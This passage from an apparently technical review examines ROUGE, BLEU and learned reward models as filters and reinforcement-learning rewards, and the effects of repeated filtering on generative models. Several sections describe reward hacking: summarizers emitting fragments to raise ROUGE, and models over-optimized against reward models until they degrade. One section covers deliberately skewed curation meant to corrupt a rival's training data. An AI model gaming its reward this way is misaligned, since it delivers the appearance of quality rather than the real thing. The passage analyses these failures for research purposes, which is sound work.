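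Adding BLEU or another overlap score to the test would not settle the matter. In Pombal and colleagues' English-to-Chinese data, BLEU and chrF had a correlation of 0.94, so using both provides little more information than using one. The correlation between BLEU and reference-free xCOMET was only 0.23. A more informative test would have people read the articles and compare summaries from the oracle-filtered and randomly filtered models, without seeing the references or knowing which model wrote each summary.

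## Training a model directly to resemble references

Developers can use similarity to a reference answer as the reward in reinforcement learning, instead of using it to filter finished outputs. Training then makes each output more or less likely depending on how closely it matches the reference.

### Why a fragment can outscore a sentence

The scoring program has the reference, but the model is given only the input, so the model learns to write whatever scores best on average over all the references that might go with that input.

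Suppose the input is a news story about a school that has shut because of a fire. The reference is equally likely to be "fire closes school", "fire shuts school" or "fire shutters school". The table shows the ROUGE-1 scores of four possible outputs.

| Output | Reference says "closes" | Reference says "shuts" | Reference says "shutters" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fire closes school" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
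| "fire school" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "fire closes shuts school" | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| "fire closes shuts shutters school" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The fragment has a higher average score than a full sentence because each verb has only a 33% chance of matching. Adding a verb raises the average score only if that chance is above 40%, which is half the fragment's score. With only two possible verbs, a full sentence would average 0.83, more than the fragment.

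ROUGE-L gives the same results as ROUGE-1 in this example. If the reward were recall alone, the output that lists all three verbs would be best, because it would always get a perfect score. ROUGE-2 favours the full sentence, because the fragment's only pair of adjacent words never matches.

A strict filter wouldn't favour the fragment either. Suppose a generator writes each full sentence 30% of the time and the fragment 10% of the time. The full sentences match the reference exactly a third of the time, so 30% of all outputs get a perfect score. A filter that keeps the top 30% keeps only those. It rewards lucky guesses, and here the lucky guesses are complete sentences. Reinforcement learning favours the output with the best average, so it can turn an occasional fragment into the model's only answer. (A looser filter that kept the top 40% would let in all the fragments, which would then make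 up a quarter of the training data.)

The fragment's advantage is tiny here, and real training might be too noisy for the model to learn from it. But a long summary contains many words that the model can't predict, and each one adds to the advantage of leaving something out.

### Reinforcement learning on ROUGE

Researchers began using evaluation scores as rewards around 2016. In ordinary training, a model predicts each word of a human-written text from the correct words before it, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Gehrmann explains that researchers hoped to remove this mismatch by training directly on the evaluation score.

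Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, tried this on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, their model wrote one summary by sampling words at random from its own probabilities, and another by always taking the most probable word. Training then minimized

$$L = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t}\log p(y^s_t)$$

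Here $y^s$ is the sampled summary, $\hat{y}$ is the other summary, $r$ is the ROUGE-L score, and $p(y^s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to word $t$ of the sampled summary. If the sampled summary scores higher, the bracket is negative and training makes that summary more likely. If it scores lower, training makes it less likely.

They compared this model with one that had only ordinary training on the human summaries, and with a third that combined the two methods. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written them.

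| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the ROUGE reward had the highest ROUGE scores and by far the least readable summaries. Their most common fault was a run of short, broken-off sentences towards the end. One summary, of a Formula 1 story, included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ended with the single word "And". It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the other two models' summaries of the story scored 42 and 44. The fire example would lead one to expect such fragments, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

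Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, a score that is harder to raise with fragments. This led to a different fault, with summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The combined method kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and had the best human ratings, though its lead over ordinary training was small. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used the same combination to keep its summaries readable, and added rewards for covering the important content and for logical consistency. According to Gehrmann, this kind of exploitation became much less common once researchers switched to scores that compare meaning instead of words.

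### Choosing the best of 2,048 summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared ROUGE with a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on them. They then had a language model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post and picked the one with the highest score from either ROUGE or a reward model.

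As the number of candidates grew, the summaries picked by ROUGE peaked in quality sooner than those picked by the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Hedging can't explain this, because the selection used each post's actual reference, just as an oracle filter does. A more likely reason is that a copy of the reference gets the highest possible ROUGE score. The references were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and they were often mediocre, so selecting for similarity to them can't be expected to yield much better ones. Human labelers gave full marks to 23% of the references, compared with 45% of the summaries by the team's best model, which was trained with a reward model.

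ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from models with ordinary training, ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time. For pairs from a model trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the reward models still agreed with the labelers 62% of the time. The reward models also detected errors that word overlap misses. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

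Reward models can fail in the same way as ROUGE, however. When the researchers trained models against an early reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. With enough training, the reward model's scores pointed in the opposite direction from people's preferences. To limit this, the team subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R = r - \beta\,\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

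The penalty is large when the model being trained gives a summary $y$ a much higher probability than the original model did. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the trained model's behaviour close to the original model's.

The average of the logarithm in this formula, called the KL divergence, measures how far training has moved a model, and it can also be calculated for selection. Picking the best of $N$ outputs corresponds to a divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.2 for the best of eight and 6.6 for the best of 2,048. The two final models that the team trained by reinforcement learning had divergences of 14 and 18. Selection would need about three million candidates per post to reach 14. These figures suggest that a score is optimized much more strongly when it serves as a reward, though they overstate the difference somewhat because reinforcement learning moves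 a model further than selection does for the same gain in reward.

### BLEU as a reward for newer models

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that word overlap can work surprisingly well as a reward for training a model to follow instructions, although the earlier results made it look like a poor one.

They first checked how often BLEU scores match people's preferences. They took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and left out ties. The prompts had no reference answers, so they had several language models write some. BLEU with five of these references picked the answer that the user preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. BLEU came close to the paper's strongest reward model, for which the paper gives two figures, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the detailed results.

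BLEU counts a phrase as a match if any of the references contains it, so extra references reduce the penalty for choosing one good wording over another. In the fire example, a program with all three references would give every complete sentence full credit for its words, and leaving out the verb would gain nothing.

Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the references. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was over 72%. With references from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it fell to 60.9%, worse than picking the longer answer.

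Chang and colleagues then trained three models with BLEU as the reward, using the same group-based method as Med-U1. They started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, with existing reference answers, some from people and some from models. From these, they trained on the 5,000 where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. GPT-4.1-mini graded the results on four benchmarks, so the evaluation didn't reuse the training reward. The table shows the averages.

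| Starting model | Before training | BLEU reward | Reward model | Ordinary training on the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |

BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model for two of the starting models and slightly better for the third. A fast implementation of BLEU also runs up to 48 times faster than the reward model used in training. With random rewards, the larger Qwen model barely improved and the smaller one got worse, so the training method alone doesn't explain the improvement.

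The results in the last column weaken the case for using BLEU as a reward. Training each model to reproduce the same reference answers, for the same number of steps, worked better than the BLEU reward for both Qwen models and about equally well for Llama. BLEU looks better in the paper's main comparison because ordinary training gets only one pass over the data there, which brought the larger Qwen model to 40.0. Matching the number of steps took nine passes. The researchers argue that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. But reinforcement learning also requires generating eight answers to every prompt, so a developer who already has the references would need some other reason to prefer it.

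One possible reason is that the BLEU-trained model is more accurate. An automatic fact-checker scored it above both alternatives on two of three sets of factual questions, though the model with ordinary training in that test was apparently the weaker, one-pass version.

Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained model and the one trained with a reward model, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model-trained model's answer in 47.5%. This supports the claim that the two models are roughly equal, but 120 pairs are too few to detect a small difference.

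After BLEU training, the larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word found in less than 1% of the references. The word barely raises the BLEU score, so the model was probably not exploiting the metric. Similarly, the model trained with a reward model began 35% of its answers with "Sure!". The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning amplified a tendency that Qwen already had.

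### Why BLEU succeeded where ROUGE had failed

Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Paulus and colleagues' summarizer was a small network that had learned to write only from news summaries. Qwen2.5 had already learned from a huge amount of text and rarely writes strings of fragments. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so these fragments would have had less opportunity to spread. This protection is limited, because Egashira and colleagues' fake Python code also started out very rare.

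The references were probably better too. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the labelers hired by Stiennon and colleagues gave the references an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave 6.23 to summaries that just copied the article's first three sentences. Length explained much of the gap, but the copied sentences still scored slightly higher after a correction for it. The researchers looked at 20 cases where labelers had strongly preferred the copied sentences, and found that the reference left out a key point in 13 and added something that wasn't in the article in 10. A model that imitated those references perfectly would have done no better than copying the opening.

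But in the BLEU experiments, the quality of the references seems to have mattered less than their length. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model averaged 42.4 after training on references from Claude and 41.9 with references from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models available at the time, it averaged 34.6, almost the same as with no training. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, while the model being trained could write at most 512. BLEU penalizes short outputs, so even the longest answer the model could write would have lost about a quarter of its score against a typical Gemini reference. Using five references at once gave 44.2, slightly less than the 45.3 from the dataset's original references alone.

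The kind of task may explain more. Before training, the Qwen model sometimes ignored the request. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, it produced a programming exercise partly in Korean. Even crude word overlap can distinguish that from a relevant answer. It can also catch some factual errors. One Chatbot Arena user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The answer with the correct figure, 6.1 billion, scored 0.18 on BLEU, while the one with wrong figures scored 0.10. BLEU agreed with people much less in mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

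If BLEU mainly helps by correcting gross failures, its value should shrink as the model approaches the quality of the references, just as ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to chance on better summaries. The test with 1,000 prompts also supports this. Training on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU scores gave an average of 45.3, while training on those with the highest gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. A filter that ranks a whole dataset by similarity instead keeps the examples that the generator already matches best. The two results are compatible because filtering can't produce a good example from a prompt where every output is bad, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually improve the outputs.

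Training may also have stopped before any exploitation became visible. Each model saw its 5,000 prompts only once. In the experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, quality rose before it fell, so a short run could have ended during the rise. Chang and colleagues say they did not fully explore longer training. A simple test would be to continue the same runs and have people compare the answers at regular intervals.

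BLEU is probably a safer reward than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L, because a fragment like "fire school" has no matching phrase and would also lose points for being short. But the trouble with ROUGE-2 in the 2017 experiment suggests that counting phrases isn't enough on its own. No experiment has separated these explanations, but a poor starting point and good references together seem to account for most of the difference.

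### Similarity as one part of a reward

Some researchers combine similarity with other rewards. Zhang and colleagues compared three rewards for the open-ended questions in Med-U1. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L only | 40.32 | 61.46 |
| Exact match only | 24.06 | 61.75 |
| Average of the two | 39.69 | 69.80 |

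Training on the average of the scores gave a much better exact-match result than training on exact match itself. The researchers think training on exact match alone made the model overfit to a small set of short answers. Metric interference makes it unclear how much the answers improved medically.

They also turned each score into a yes-or-no reward by counting an answer as correct if it passed a cutoff. The choice of cutoff can determine whether hedging increases the reward. In the fire example, a cutoff of 0.75 would reward "fire school" every time and a full sentence only a third of the time. A cutoff of 0.9 would never reward "fire school".

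Su and colleagues trained a peer-review model using a learned measure of similarity to human reviews as a reward. They added rewards for including the required sections, staying between 2,000 and 10,000 characters, searching the literature a reasonable number of times and citing only papers the model had retrieved. People preferred the trained model's reviews to human-written ones in 85% of comparisons, up from 80% for the starting model. All the reported percentages are multiples of five, so there may have been as few as 20 comparisons per model, in which case the improvement is a single comparison. The learned similarity score rose considerably during training, while ROUGE-L fell slightly. The clearest improvement was in citations. The starting model usually cited at least one paper it hadn't retrieved, and the trained model rarely did, because of the citation reward.

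Word overlap can also help to stabilize a learned reward. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations of video subtitles from those of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. It was 99.5% accurate. But when they trained Qwen against it, Qwen began adding content that wasn't in the original subtitles, and the reward model gave these translations high scores. Judged by GPT-4o, the translations first improved and then got worse, even as the reward kept rising.

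Li and colleagues responded by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the translator's latest outputs. This alone was unstable, so they also trained the reward model to predict each translation's BLEU score and used the prediction as part of the reward. They preferred the prediction to BLEU itself because individual references can contain errors, and a model trained on many references is less sensitive to errors in any one.

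## What repeated rounds of filtering do to a model

A filter that keeps one output in eight can make a habit at most eight times as common per round. If developers keep retraining the generator on what the filter kept, a habit in 0.1% of outputs could reach 6.4% after two rounds and 51% after three. Improvements can build up in the same way.

Two theories differ on what a model converges to under repeated filtering. Yi and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, the model converges to the filter's own estimate of the correct answer. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs.

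### One round: less random error, more bias

Yi and colleagues' theory covers linear regression, as in the earlier example where a filter estimated y as 2.1 times x. With suitably chosen inputs, the regression splits into separate problems that are easier to follow, each of which involves estimating a single mean.

Suppose the true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer has $n_0$ real values and uses their average as the model's estimate of the mean. The expected squared error of this estimate is $1/n_0$, all of it due to chance. The model then generates synthetic values from a bell curve centered on its estimate. The filter keeps only the values inside a fixed interval, and their average becomes the new estimate.

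Filtering reduces the error due to chance. If the estimate is too high, more of the generated values lie above the interval, and removing them pulls the average back down. But the pull is towards the middle of the interval, so it adds bias if the middle is not the true mean. Yi and colleagues show that the squared error after one round is approximately

$$\frac{m_2}{n_1} + m_1^2 + \frac{m_2^2 + m_1 m_3}{n_0}$$

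Here $n_1$ is the number of synthetic values kept. The other three numbers describe the values the filter would keep from correctly distributed data. $m_1$ is their mean, $m_2$ is their variance, which is always below 1, and $m_3$ measures how lopsided they are. The first term approaches zero as the amount of synthetic data grows. If the interval is centred on the true mean, $m_1$ and $m_3$ are zero, and the error falls from $1/n_0$ to $m_2^2/n_0$.

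Suppose the filter keeps values from −0.9 to 1.1, so its midpoint is off by 0.1. With plenty of synthetic data, one round lowers the squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0059 if the developer started with 100 real values, but raises it from 0.0010 to 0.0051 if the developer started with 1,000. The break-even point is about 180 real values. The filter therefore helps a weak model and harms a strong one, which fits the eigenvalue experiment, where a model that was already better than the filtered data got worse after training on it.

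### Many rounds: convergence to the filter's centre

A second round pulls the estimate further towards the middle of the interval, which Yi and colleagues call the filter's "knowledge center". Write $c$ for this centre, $\hat\mu_k$ for the estimate after $k$ rounds, and $n_j$ for the number of synthetic values kept in round $j$, counting from zero. In the one-dimensional case with a standard deviation of 1, they prove that

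$$\mathbb{E}(\hat\mu_k - c)^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}(\hat\mu_0 - c)^2 + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\rho^{2(k-j)-1}}{n_j}$$

for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The first term is the original distance from the centre, which shrinks in every round. The second is leftover noise, which disappears if the amount of synthetic data grows without limit. The true mean does not appear in the formula.

With unlimited synthetic data, each round follows a simple rule. If the filter keeps values from $a$ to $b$ and the current mean is $\mu$, the next mean is

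$$\mu + \frac{\varphi(a-\mu) - \varphi(b-\mu)}{\Phi(b-\mu) - \Phi(a-\mu)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of it. Suppose the filter keeps values from −0.5 to 1.5. A model that starts at the true mean of 0 moves to (0.352 − 0.130)/(0.933 − 0.309), or about 0.36. The table follows this model and two others that start in the wrong place.

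| Round | Starts at 0 (correct) | Starts at −0.6 | Starts at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.60 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The model that starts out correct gets worse in every round. The model that starts at 1.2 improves throughout but is still off by 0.5. The one that starts at −0.6 is closest to the truth after one round, then loses most of its improvement.

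The acceptance rate does not show this. The filter accepts 62% of the values from the correct model and 68% of those from the final, incorrect one.

Yi and colleagues conclude in their discussion that an unbiased filter gives lasting improvement, a slightly biased one gives early gains that level off or reverse, and a strongly biased one can cause collapse. They are less careful in their abstract, where they write that with an external filter, "synthetic retraining will not cause model collapse". The first column of the table meets their own definition of collapse, which is a long-run error greater than the initial one.

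A stricter filter makes the model converge faster, but to the same point. Near the centre, each round removes about 92% of the remaining distance if the interval is one standard deviation wide, 71% if it is two wide, and 23% if it is four wide. Even a perfectly centred filter needs several rounds, because unlimited synthetic data would remove the noise in a round but not the remaining distance.

Without a filter, nothing pulls the estimate toward any particular value, so random errors accumulate. If each model trains on 100 values from the previous one, every round adds 0.01 to the expected squared error, which reaches 0.4 after 40 rounds. In this setting, a filter centred on the truth and two standard deviations wide would prevent collapse by holding the error at about 0.003.

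The filter must have both a lower and an upper cut-off, however. Suppose it keeps everything above −0.5. A model that starts at 0 moves to 0.51, 0.79, 0.99 and 1.13 in the first four rounds. It keeps rising without limit, but more slowly each round because fewer values fall below the cut-off. It would need several hundred rounds to reach 3. (The printed theorem gives the limit in this case as minus infinity, but the logic of the proof gives plus infinity.) A filter that sets a minimum length for summaries but no maximum could lengthen them in the same way.

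### Experiments with handwritten digits

Yi and colleagues first tested the theorem in a 60-round regression simulation. With a biased filter, the model converged to the filter's centre instead of the truth, and it converged faster when the filter was stricter.

They then trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images. The filter was a separate network trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones. In each round, it kept the 10% of images it rated most realistic for each digit. Selecting within each digit prevented the easy digits from crowding out the others.

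The researchers measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). When the filter had trained on all 60,000 real images, FID fell quickly and then levelled off. The best model reached 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all the real images. Without a filter, the images became much worse.

The generator thus gained much of the benefit of the 60,000 images without training on them. But a developer who had those images could have got a better FID by using them directly. Filters trained on fewer real images led to an earlier plateau or worse images. When the generator had started with all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved FID, but it still prevented the collapse seen without a filter.

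A related 50-round experiment gave less favourable results on another measure, the negative ELBO, which roughly indicates how improbable a model finds real test images (lower is better). The score improved for 10 to 15 rounds, then got worse and ended at about 111, compared with 92.12 for a generator trained on all the real images. Adding more synthetic images per round sped up the early improvement but led to nearly the same final value, as the theory predicts.

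The retrained models' FID kept improving even as the negative ELBO worsened, so FID alone would not have revealed the decline. The filter checked only whether each image looked real. A generator can pass such a filter by producing sharp digits in a few common styles, even as it becomes less and less likely to produce unusual handwriting. Yi and colleagues suspect something similar, and say their filter disproportionately rejected the kinds of digit that were hard to generate.

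### Fifteen rounds of news summaries

The news experiment used only one measure. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M (135 million parameters) on 12.5% of the XSum training set. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote one summary of every training article by greedy decoding. An oracle filter kept the 12.5% of summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 scores, and the researchers retrained the model on those.

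The average ROUGE-1 score on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, the score fluctuated around its starting value. Yi and colleagues write on their conference poster that the filtering "consistently improves summary quality". The poster's chart covers only scores from 0.145 to 0.165, so the gain was less than 0.02. If summaries and references were 20 words long, that would be less than one extra matching word for every two summaries.

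The extra ROUGE-1 matches don't show whether the summaries became more accurate. Many XSum references contain details that the article doesn't support, so a model whose summaries match them more closely may be getting better at finding the main point or may be adding more unsupported details. ROUGE-1 also scores each summary separately, so it can't show whether the summaries of different articles have become more alike.

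*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* offers a useful comparison.

The 2026 paper had a model write up to 256 candidate summaries of each XSum article, then used ROUGE-1 to choose the one that agreed best with the others. This raised the ROUGE-1 score by 2.97 points but BERTScore by only 0.66. The two scores have different scales, so the gap does not prove that most of the ROUGE-1 gain came without better summaries, but it is consistent with the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues found in translation.

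Variety needs to be measured separately, preferably with a metric that doesn't depend on the model. *No Model Required* (2026) discusses a filter that keeps the text a model predicts least well. Earlier work found that this filter delays collapse, but only as measured by the model's own entropy and perplexity. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which filtering for linguistic acceptability made collapse worse.

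The plateau in the news experiment is weak evidence for the theorem, because most training procedures stop improving eventually. The theorem also assumes that the generator produces varied values around its estimate, so that the filter can keep the better ones. Greedy decoding produces one summary per article, which the filter can only keep or drop. The model can therefore improve on the other articles only by learning from the ones it already summarizes well.

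### Choosing outputs by reward

Ferbach and colleagues started from how people use image generators. Midjourney shows a user four images for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from the images users chose.

In their theory, the generator produces $K$ outputs, and a person picks one with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the output's reward. The next model trains only on the chosen outputs and reproduces their distribution exactly. If $K$ is very large, each round multiplies the probability of every output by $e$ to the power of its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

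$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Suppose a generator has three possible outputs, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and starts by producing them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Suppose also that the reward is an imperfect proxy for quality, and that the outputs' true quality is 0, 1 and 0.6.

| Round | Share with reward 0 | Share with reward 0.5 | Share with reward 1 | Average quality |
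|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 15% | 34% | 51% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 19% | 78% | 0.66 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% | 0.61 |

The average reward rises in every round, but average quality peaks after about four rounds and then falls. The output with the best true quality becomes more common at first, while its reward is above average. It starts to disappear once most of the other outputs are the one with a reward of 1.

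Ferbach and colleagues prove that only the outputs with the highest reward remain in the end, as long as the original model had some chance of producing them. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. The researchers also give a minimum for the gain in each round:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] \ge \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^r)}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest possible reward. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance of $e^r$ among the current outputs, so it shrinks as selection makes the outputs less varied. No output can become more than $K$ times as common in one round, so a smaller $K$ slows the process but doesn't change the end point.

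The theory also links repeated filtering to reinforcement learning. When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds give the same model as maximizing the reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/t$, so each extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used this kind of penalty to keep a model close to its original behaviour.

To illustrate the theory, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability a classifier assigned to "airplane", the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes.

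That outcome is unsurprising, since the reward was higher for airplanes. In a more informative test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. This reward didn't explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal. Mixing in real images kept the proportions roughly even. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) also attributes this kind of narrowing to selection by a single objective, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards.

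*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to people whose preferences vary. It also proves that, without real data, a tiny change in the rewards can completely change what the model converges to. If two outputs have rewards of 1 and 0.99, only the first survives, but adding 0.02 to the second reverses the result. This matters less over a few rounds, since after ten rounds a difference of 0.01 changes the ratio between the two outputs by only about 10%.

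### Why the two theories end in different places

The two theories differ mainly in whether the variety removed by filtering comes back. In the theory of Yi and colleagues, the model learns only a mean, and the theory assumes that the variety returns in every round. In the example with the interval from −0.5 to 1.5, the values kept in the first round have a standard deviation of about 0.53, but the next model still generates values with a standard deviation of 1. In the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, the model copies the distribution of the kept data, so the removed variety never returns.

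If the model in the interval example copied the kept data exactly, all its values would lie between −0.5 and 1.5 after one round. The filter would then accept everything, so later rounds would change nothing, and the mean would stay at 0.36 instead of moving to 0.5. In terms of rewards, all the accepted values share the highest reward, so they keep their original proportions.

A filter that keeps a fixed share of outputs is harsher, because it keeps rejecting the lowest-ranked ones no matter how good they become. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, study a filter that keeps the share closest to a target. Their model is a normal distribution, and each round re-estimates its mean and variance. They prove that if the model starts close enough to the target, its mean converges to the target and its variance shrinks to zero.

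Repeated filtering can quickly reduce the variety in a model's outputs. The standard deviation falls to about 38% of its previous value in each round if the mean is already at the target, the filter keeps the closest half of the outputs, and each model trains only on the latest data. After three rounds, it is about 5% of the original.

Qiao and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero, though much more slowly, if developers keep the original real data and add each round's selected data to it. Schaeffer and colleagues' reassurance about accumulating data rested on results for unfiltered data, so it does not fully apply here. When developers select data towards a target, each round adds data from a narrower range, and the original data becomes a smaller share of the total.

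### Repeated filtering against fixed references

The theory of Ferbach and colleagues fits ROUGE filtering better. The score has a maximum of 1 and the reference for each article stays the same, so, unlike with the one-sided cut-off, the model cannot drift without limit. A filter that ranks summaries by ROUGE also favours closer matches instead of treating all accepted summaries alike. And a language model learns how varied its training examples are as well as their average characteristics.

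Zhao and colleagues note that their results apply to each prompt separately. If the generator writes many summaries of the same article in every round, selection should eventually leave only those closest to the reference. If ROUGE-1 measures the similarity, these could include summaries that use the reference's words in a different order. In mathematics, a filter that checks only the final answer gives every correct solution the same score, so different ways of solving a problem can remain in the data.

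This describes articles that have references. For a new article, the model has to predict what a reference would contain, and the outcome depends on how developers select the training data. In the earlier example, 80% of references use "close" and 20% use "shut", and nothing in an article indicates which verb its reference uses. The generator starts by using each verb half the time, and the filter keeps a summary only if its verb matches the reference's.

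If the generator writes one summary per article and the filter selects across the dataset, a summary with "close" is four times as likely to survive as one with "shut". The odds in favour of "close" quadruple each round, so its share rises from 50% to 80%, 94% and 98% over three rounds. "Shut" almost disappears, although a fifth of the human writers chose it.

If the generator instead writes many summaries of each article and the filter keeps the best one, every article contributes one summary with the same verb as its reference, so the share of "close" rises to 80% and stays there. Selecting within each article can therefore preserve the variety of the references instead of amplifying the most common choice, as selecting across the dataset does. Greedy decoding reduces variety even more, because a generator that slightly prefers "close" would write it every time. The 15-round news experiment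 combined greedy decoding with selection across the dataset, so its model may have lost a good deal of variety, a loss that ROUGE-1 doesn't measure.

The mix of articles doesn't narrow in quite the same way, because the generator summarizes the whole training set in each round. But if training on routine stories makes the generator worse at summarizing unusual ones, fewer summaries of unusual stories will pass the filter in the next round.

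### References that cover only part of the task

The references may also be too narrow. Qiao and colleagues have in mind hospitals and banks that cannot share their data, so each has references for only some kinds of cases. When the researchers used only airplane pictures as references for CIFAR-10, the generator quickly lost the other classes.

They also tested less extreme cases, with real images spread unevenly among ten organizations. The table shows FID after ten rounds for random selection and for two filters that compare generated images with the real ones. One picks the images whose neural network features are closest to the average for the real images. The other picks a set whose features vary in a similar way to those of the real images. STL-10 is another dataset of everyday objects and animals, and CelebA contains faces.

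| Selection | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the average | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Similar variation | 115 | 131 | 92 |

Both filters did worse than chance on the two varied datasets but better than chance on faces, perhaps because faces are similar enough that even a narrow set of references is a reasonable guide. Filtering helped when the references were evenly distributed. These filters compared every image with the same set of references, whereas a summarization filter has a separate reference for each article. The closest equivalent in summarization would be a dataset with references for only some kinds of story.

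### Deliberately skewed selection

People may also distort the selection on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that hires people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, so that the rival trains its next model on them. They extend the theory of Ferbach and colleagues to a mixture of honest and malicious users.

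If malicious choices are positively correlated with honest preferences among the model's current outputs, the average reward for honest users still rises. If they are negatively correlated, the theory no longer guarantees improvement, and the model may fluctuate or move away from what honest users want. Wei and Zhang also show that adding real data is not a sufficient defence.

A flawed score can have the same effect without any malice. When $K$ is very large and a proxy score $s$ makes all the choices, the change in average quality $Q$ in one round is

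$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,\,e^{s})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{s}]}$$

where both the covariance and the average are taken over the current model's outputs. Quality rises while it is positively correlated with $e^s$ and falls once the correlation turns negative. In the example with three outputs, this happens after the fourth round.

A filter that worked in the first round may do harm in the tenth, even if nobody has changed it. In experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, ROUGE's agreement with human readers fell to chance as the summaries improved. If that happens during repeated filtering, later rounds will mostly select summaries for their wording.

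## Correct outputs that teach the wrong behaviour

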